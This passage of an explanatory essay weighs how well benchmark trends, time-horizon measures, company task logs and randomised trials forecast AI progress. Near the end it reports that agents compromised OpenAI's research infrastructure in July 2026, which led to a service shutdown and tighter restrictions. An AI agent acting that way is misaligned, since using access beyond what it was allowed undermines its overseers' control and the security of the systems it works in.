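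The benchmark was faulty, however. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. A model could score higher by reproducing the particular solution that the tests accept, which is easier if it has seen the problem before. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Part of the six-point error may therefore come from the benchmark's faults. The forecasters could not have detected these faults from the curve, which they had assumed would level off at 100%.

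### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks in the set that should take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

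By early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in its November update, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 80 hours in December, twice her 80th percentile. A single result that high would not show that her intervals were too narrow, since outcomes should exceed an 80th percentile one time in five. It may also never be clear whether her forecast was right, because METR's measurements become unreliable for tasks this long.

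A larger set of forecasts comes from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the panel's predictions and his own with events up to October 2026. He joined the panel in August 2025 and was usually more optimistic than its other members.

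| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

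Todd had not expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 97% until 2030. At the end of 2025 the best score was 40%, which was already above his forecast for the end of 2026. Some of the gain since then may be due to the corrected questions that Epoch introduced in June 2026.

By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that when they promised something in six months, a good estimate would have been six to 18 months. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

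Todd made five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and the other two were far above them. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so the number of misses is unremarkable. Their size is more informative, and Todd gives two reasons for it. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both roughly double the odds of success, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by less than a quarter.

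Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and unsolved problems.

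*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. According to Todd, the group later graded real progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the first 18 months brought about 13 to 16 months of the progress it described. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

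The scenario described the path the group found most likely, not the median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median, so the event will probably happen after the most likely date. Some delay was therefore to be expected and doesn't show that the group's full set of probabilities was wrong.

### Whether the errors share a direction

Most of these forecasts were too low, but the way people choose and score questions exaggerates the pattern. A question about the end of 2026 can be settled early only if progress is fast. Scoring such questions in October therefore counts all the forecasts that have already proved too low, while those that may prove too high are still open. One of the open forecasts was Todd's own median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may turn out too optimistic.

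Low starting scores have a similar effect. If the best model scores 5% on a test, later scores can be up to 95 points higher but at most 5 points lower, which leaves much more room for a surprisingly good result than for a disappointing one. Benchmark designers prefer low starting scores because an easy test would soon be useless.

The choice of benchmarks also affects these comparisons. Pimpale and colleagues looked for tests that were difficult and popular, with solutions that were easy to verify. These criteria are sensible for a forecasting study, but they favor the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best and which developers have most reason to improve. Popular forecasting contests leave out skills with no accepted test, and some of those skills may be improving slowly. Resistance to altered images, the exception in Steinhardt's contest, had an accepted test but got less attention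 from developers.

Selection doesn't fully explain why some results exceeded the forecasts. Revenue and the share of work done with AI, which are not benchmarks, were also higher than most of the panel expected, although by much less than the mathematics scores were. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The forecasts were least accurate on tests with answers that a computer can check, and most accurate on the wider economy.

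The recent misses also share a cause. Nearly all come from the same 18 months, when benchmark progress stayed on a faster trend that many forecasters had expected to fade. So together with Steinhardt's contest, they count as perhaps two or three independent cases of people underestimating AI. A forecaster could reasonably raise the median in response, but should also widen the interval, because the next error could be in the opposite direction.

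### When the rate itself changes

If the rate of progress changes after a forecast is fitted, the forecast's error grows every month, and the change can take a long time to confirm. Its estimated date and size also depend on the measure. Epoch AI compares a 90% acceleration in its own index in April 2024 with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. It links both to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step.

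Adding a break to a trend line lets it fit past data at least as well, so a better fit alone can't show that the rate changed. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight trend shapes, starting with a single straight line, and used the Bayesian information criterion to place the break. This score improves with a closer fit but worsens with each extra constant in the formula.

Epoch also had to allow for how often companies release models. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one point a month. If the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average about three months behind its best internal one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average delay shrinks to about two weeks, and public scores gain an extra 2.5 points even though research went no faster. Connecting the releases with a sloping line, instead of holding the score flat until the next release,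 removes much of this effect.

The most detailed evidence of a recent change is METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, the source of the estimate that the company's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR's staff also interviewed around 15 people. Based on all their evidence, including some they could not publish, they judge that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

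According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the three newest unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Like dprkay, he allows for a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, and he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, had similarly raised the possibility that later models might return to a slower pace if Anthropic used more computation for that model than its usual trend implied.

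Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year when its behaviour changed, and one year later it is 13.5 points above the old trend. The rate may have risen to 1.9 times the old one, since 0.9 × 15 is 13.5. The index may instead have jumped by 7.5 points and then risen at 1.4 times the old rate, or jumped by 13.5 points with no lasting change in its rate. The table shows how far the old trend would fall short under each explanation.

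| Time since the change | 1.9 times the old rate | Jump of 7.5 points, then 1.4 times the old rate | Jump of 13.5 points, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.5 points | 13.5 points | 13.5 points |
| 2 years | 27 points | 19.5 points | 13.5 points |
| 3 years | 40.5 points | 25.5 points | 13.5 points |

After one year, the old forecast is equally wrong under all three explanations, so scores from that point can't show which one is right. If the old trend predicted a score of 50% by then on a test as steep as the examples in the previous section (a = 0.15), the actual score would be about 88%. After three years, the explanations' forecasts differ by 27 points, nearly two years of progress at the old rate. Scores from before and after the supposed jump help, but there are only a few models on either side of it, and more are needed to tell which explanation is right.

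### What caused the acceleration

Whether the faster rate lasts depends on its cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. Its best guess, Infobae reports, is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, removing 80% of the extra 0.9 would leave Anthropic progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

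Part of the evidence is that the faster growth began around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code for hours without help. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal, mostly as an assistant. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, making it only 1.85 times as fast.

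Other causes probably mattered too. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. 80,000 Hours lists hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. Spending is hard to separate from AI's contribution, because Anthropic has to pay for the chips that run its AI assistants and test their ideas. If a larger budget lets researchers run ten times as many AI agents, the result depends on both the money and the agents. Forecasters who credit the agents will expect progress to speed up further progress, while those who credit the budget will expect progress to slow when budget growth does.

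Anthropic's growth also looks less unusual when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's flagship models gained about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, hardly more than the earlier trend. But OpenAI's published training losses fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. A doubling at Anthropic doesn't establish a doubling across the industry, so an industry-wide forecast should not simply use the figure of 1.9.

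METR says it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours checkable tasks, the early period may have been slow, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. In the other direction, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, more of the research may soon be automated, and the index has sometimes grown less than real-world impact. METR found no shortage of computation, data or ideas that would block progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

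Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted. That may be true, but readers would have to trust METR's judgement on the point in dispute.

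METR's findings changed the minds of some informed people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge the result with public data and ended up convinced by it.

A precise figure mattered to Anthropic because it had committed to stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were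 low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, no benchmark trend could have shown whether the factor was above or below 2 in August.

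## Whether test scores predict performance in real work

A time horizon summarises how a model did on a set of test tasks, but an employer needs to know how it will do on other tasks. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds for the work the test is meant to represent. A driving test has high external validity if the people who pass it go on to drive safely in traffic, and it probably has more than a written exam on the rules of the road.

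In the paper that introduced time horizons, METR's researchers acknowledged that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". They later narrowed the paper's title by adding the word "software", making it *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

### What automatic scoring leaves out

A program can score a task only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as a correct result. Test designers therefore write down everything the solver needs, separate the task from other work, and choose results that a computer can check quickly. Lee points out in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people, and that what needs doing is sometimes unclear.

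A test might ask a model to write a function that sorts dates correctly in twenty listed cases. In a company, the same job might begin with a customer complaining that her invoices are in the wrong order. A programmer has to find out whether she is right, which program sorts the invoices, and whether the accounts department relies on the current order. The test measures only the writing of the function, which may be the smallest part of the job.

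When the best models had horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why they had not automated more hour-long work. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but people still spent much of their time on them. Epoch AI attributed this partly to people underusing AI, but more to the limits of the systems.

Outside METR's tasks, too, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success rate. METR also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

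A benchmark can cover more kinds of work if human experts score it instead of a program. OpenAI took this approach in GDPval, a 2025 benchmark covering 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, and graders compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in most sectors.

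The models did best when the prompt contained all the necessary context. They appeared to do worse in occupations that require building relationships over time or working out what a client really wants. GDPval's tasks did not need to be scored automatically, but they were still well specified and self-contained.

### OpenAI's records of its own work

AI companies can study the tasks their own staff give to AI instead of inventing tasks. OpenAI did this in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, using only tasks for which it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person.

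The 18 November update *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

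| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Success rates varied less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, the rates were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

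A project usually needs several kinds of work, so an agent's lowest success rates matter more than its average. If a project required the agent to write serving code, launch a training run and monitor it, and success at each step were independent, the agent would complete all three without help about 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79).

Agents can still be worth using at these success rates. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and writing the request and checking the result takes half an hour. Before subtracting that half hour, delegating saves about 1.4 hours of work on average at a success rate of 46%, and 45 minutes at 25%. If checking is harder and the half hour becomes an hour, delegating at 25% wastes time. The time spent checking is therefore as important as the success rate, and a time horizon doesn't include it. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appeared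 to have finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computation a day at list prices. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. But some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed said that agents lacked "research taste". When those who worked on post-training and safety monitoring named the main ideas behind the company's latest models, they credited people with all of them.

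### Google's figures and Naam's comparison

Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model in the autumn of 2026, but for only one period. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks that take about nine minutes. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are being automated while humans remain involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that he often had no way to tell what the report's scores meant.

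Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can handle in real research. Among the models METR has measured, five more points on Epoch's Capabilities Index go with roughly a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so Naam estimates newer models' benchmark horizons from their index scores. In the companies' own data, he finds 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The benchmark estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

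Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. Both are longer than the four hours in METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, so Naam has extended the relationship between index and horizon beyond that model. If an index score were five points too high for this purpose, the true gap would be half as large, which at OpenAI would still be more than 16-fold. If the score were five points too low, the gap would be twice as large.

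### Help, unclear requests and the choice of tasks

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and involve no human help, while a researcher at OpenAI can interrupt an agent, correct it or change the request. In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

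Suppose agents succeed at 40 of 100 tasks, 20 of them with help from researchers. Counting only unaided successes lowers the success rate from 40% to 20%. If the odds of success fall with task length as steeply as in the earlier time-horizon example (a slope of 0.6), it also makes the horizon about three times shorter. The stricter count is right for forecasting whether a system can work alone. But it can understate skill, because researchers sometimes step in when the agent would have recovered on its own, or because they forgot to mention something.

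OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, so the system may only be able to complete much shorter tasks without help.

Some requests were probably ambiguous or impossible, and some failures came from faulty tools. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this before calculating the 16 minutes, so these problems don't explain the 33-fold gap unless his allowance was too small. It's debatable whether he should have made the allowance. Ambiguous requests are normal in offices, and a system that can't handle them is less useful there, however well it codes.

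Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as OpenAI did in September, could bias the success rate up or down. If a quarter of all tasks had no clear outcome and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate over all tasks could be from about 35% to 60%.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as both Infobae and iXBT report. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task: monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rose from 30% to 50% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. To produce the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, monitoring's share would have to grow by about 43 percentage points. Changes in delegation could therefore account for some of the rise, but only a drastic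 change could account for all of it.

The published rates could also understate how much the agents improved, if the tasks within each length band became harder. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Giving old and new agents the same sample of real requests would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, although it would turn the requests into a fixed benchmark.

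The short tasks that researchers delegate may be especially unrepresentative. A researcher can do an easy ten-minute job almost as quickly as she can describe it, so the ten-minute jobs she delegates may be unusually awkward. This would lower the success rate in the range where Naam finds the 80% horizons. METR's tasks aren't a neutral sample either, because METR designs them to be slightly beyond what it expects future models to manage.

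### Insiders' hours and outsiders' hours

Naam's comparison may also use two different measures of human time. METR times people who have the right skills but don't know the particular project. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours. Someone who works on the project every day might need only 20 minutes.

If OpenAI's and Google's estimates refer to their own experienced staff, an hour in those estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's. Naam accepts that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. Dividing his gaps by ten leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1, the smallest this correction can produce. A threefold difference in speed would leave 11 and 14. The correction is uncertain because the companies' task lengths are also estimates. Timing a few dozen employees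 on tasks from the logs would be an inexpensive way to check those lengths.

Like a stricter success rate, a gap that stays the same size delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings.

| Size of the gap | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 41 times | 19 months | 38 months |
| 33 times | 18 months | 35 months |
| 4.1 times | 7 months | 14 months |
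| 3.3 times | 6 months | 12 months |

At METR's recent growth rate, even the full gap Naam describes would put AI performance on real work only about a year and a half behind performance on the benchmark. Ignoring that lag would cause a serious error in a forecast for next year but a modest one in a forecast for 2035. Naam grants that exponential growth makes up such differences quickly, so his case for much slower progress depends on whether the gap is growing.

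### Whether the gap is growing

Naam finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula from the section on trends needs two points to fix a model's slope and horizon, and OpenAI gives two for March and two for October. Placing the bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives these values:

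| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the log odds of success per doubling of task length | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's, but partly by coincidence, because he adjusted the success rates first and this calculation uses them unadjusted.

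How well test scores predict performance in real work depends heavily on the success rate required. At 50%, the horizon (the length of task agents can complete at that rate) doubled about every five months on real work, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months on METR's checkable tasks. If both rates continued, the ratio between the two horizons would double about every 13 months. At 80%, the horizon on real work barely grew. The agents improved a great deal on long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, which suggests that they remained unreliable on short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on METR's own tasks, with a record 50% horizon and an ordinary 80% horizon.

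The 80% row is much less certain than the 50% row, because it extends a curve drawn through two points to tasks far shorter than those at either point. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 12 to 21. The true growth could be close to zero or more than a doubling. At 50%, the same rounding still leaves the doubling time between about four and six months.

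The difference matters for forecasting. Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that fill an eight-hour working day, at 80% success, requires about five doublings. That would take about a year and a half at METR's recent rate, two years at a doubling time of five months, and nearly eight years at 19 months.

Events at OpenAI make the months Naam chose hard to interpret. On 20 July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service its training runs used and restored it with many more restrictions. In August it required researchers to work with its Astra model in more secure environments. Agents may have failed more often because of blocked tools or missing permissions, and researchers may have switched to other models. Either would slow the growth of the internal horizon even if the best model's abilities stayed the same. OpenAI also revised its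 method for the November report, which makes comparisons with September's figures less reliable.

The companies' data therefore give strong evidence of a gap, weaker evidence that it is growing at 50% success, and little evidence about its growth at 80%. The data also come from only one kind of employer. AI researchers know how to instruct agents and can build tools for them, which should make the gap smaller than in an ordinary office. However, their work may be harder to automate than much office work.

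### Randomised trials

Company logs show how often an agent succeeded, but not what people would have achieved without it. A randomised trial shows this by selecting at random who may use AI, or for which tasks. Three such trials tested whether models that did well on benchmarks also helped people do real work.

Language models in mid-2025 did very well on written biology tests, which had raised fears that they could teach novices dangerous skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

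About 5% of the group with language models (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group (five people). These numbers are too small to draw a conclusion from this difference alone. But the group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

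The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit from those models but not a moderate one. Someone forecasting from written test scores would probably have expected a larger benefit. Handling cells and liquids requires practical skill that no written test measures, and novices may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help.

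For its first trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

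The developers were insiders who knew their projects extremely well, and an outsider might have gained time from the same tools. Their mistaken impressions are a reason for caution about surveys like OpenAI's, in which researchers say how much they value their agents. Those researchers were using far better systems, however, and could be right.

METR reported results from a second trial in February 2026, covering tasks from August 2025 onwards. Developers who had also been in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, so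 the trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to the current speed-up and began to redesign the experiment.

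## Surprises that no fixed test was measuring

A forecast can fail even when its test resembles real work, because something changes that nobody was measuring. Forecasters who fit a curve to old scores assume that people will keep using models in the same way, one at a time and with the same kind of harness. They also assume that a few thousand trials reveal everything important a model does, and that a model behaves the same in a test as it does elsewhere. All of these assumptions have proved unreliable. These surprises differ from the abrupt jumps with scale described earlier, where researchers had the right test and went wrong only by relying on the trend.

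### New ways of using an existing model

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models reasoned much better when the prompt contained a few problems with the working written out. The technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, needed no further training. Forecasters' graphs of test scores against training computation did not account for it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as an equivalent increase in training computation. The calculation has four steps:

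1. Measure the score of a model trained with a given amount of computation, C.
2. Measure the score again with the new technique.
3. Estimate the larger amount of computation, C′, that a developer would need to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens, so their training computation is proportional to their size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did. Matching that improvement through training alone would therefore have taken at least 540/62, or about nine, times the training computation. Training computation has recently grown about fivefold a year, so a ninefold increase takes about 16 months. Chain-of-thought prompting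 also made the answers longer, and they took up to ten times as much computation to produce.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Any extra training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

| Technique | Equivalent increase in training computation | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
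|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 times on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | more than 20 times on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Having a trained grader pick the best of 100 answers | more than 26 times on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on instructions and human preferences | more than 3,900 times for following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

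The ninefold gain in the last row is for school mathematics, and it doesn't mean the model improved overall as much as it would have with nine times the training computation. More training computation improves nearly everything a model does, while a technique may help with only one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single estimate. When they repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

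The measure can't be used for tasks that the unaided model can't do at all, because C′ can't be estimated for them. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and got it to plan and run chemical syntheses, which a language model alone cannot do, however high it scores. Many techniques start to work only once models are large enough, so trying them on small models may not help predict what they will do later.

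Late in 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason step by step, at length, before answering. The next model in the series, o3, achieved the abstract-reasoning result that had surprised Bengio and other experts. Anyone forecasting from loss was unlikely to predict that result, because the loss doesn't reflect such reasoning.

Users can now often choose how much a model reasons, which makes the effect of reasoning easier to measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six reasoning settings. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve every game. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses.

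| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points without any change to the model. But a little reasoning halved the score compared with none, so a forecaster who had only the first two rows would have concluded that reasoning does harm. The maximum setting also cost the least, perhaps because a model that thinks longer about each move wastes fewer moves. Reasoning effort is therefore a poor measure of the total computation a system uses, and a plot of score against money spent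 would have shown scores falling as spending rose.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness mattered even more than the reasoning setting. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work.

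On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. When reasoning effort was the same for both, the gap ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. On the games the model solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

News coverage mostly compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch article made the same comparison without mentioning this. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement for successive models from one company, but 62.7% is about 37 points below the 99.9%.

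Forecasters had some warning. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how the same two features affected GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

As with SWE-bench Verified, nobody could have judged a forecast that didn't name its harness. The right score to forecast depends on the forecast's purpose. An investor comparing two companies' models needs scores from the standard harness, so that any difference comes from the models. A developer deciding which safeguards to prepare needs the higher score, because customers will have the better harness.

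Another reason ARC Prize keeps the standard harness is that it believes a system with truly general intelligence should succeed even under minimal conditions. This is a reasonable way to define a goal, but it makes the lower score a worse guide to what people can do with the system now.

One drawback of aiming at the best available harness is that the harness may account for part of the performance. In a more elaborate setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and tools that the human players didn't have. This is less of a problem with the adapter, which supplies memory but no help with any particular game.

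ARC Prize was wrong about how many moves AI systems would need, which its benchmark did measure. Before launching the benchmark, the organisation expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

### Many agents at once

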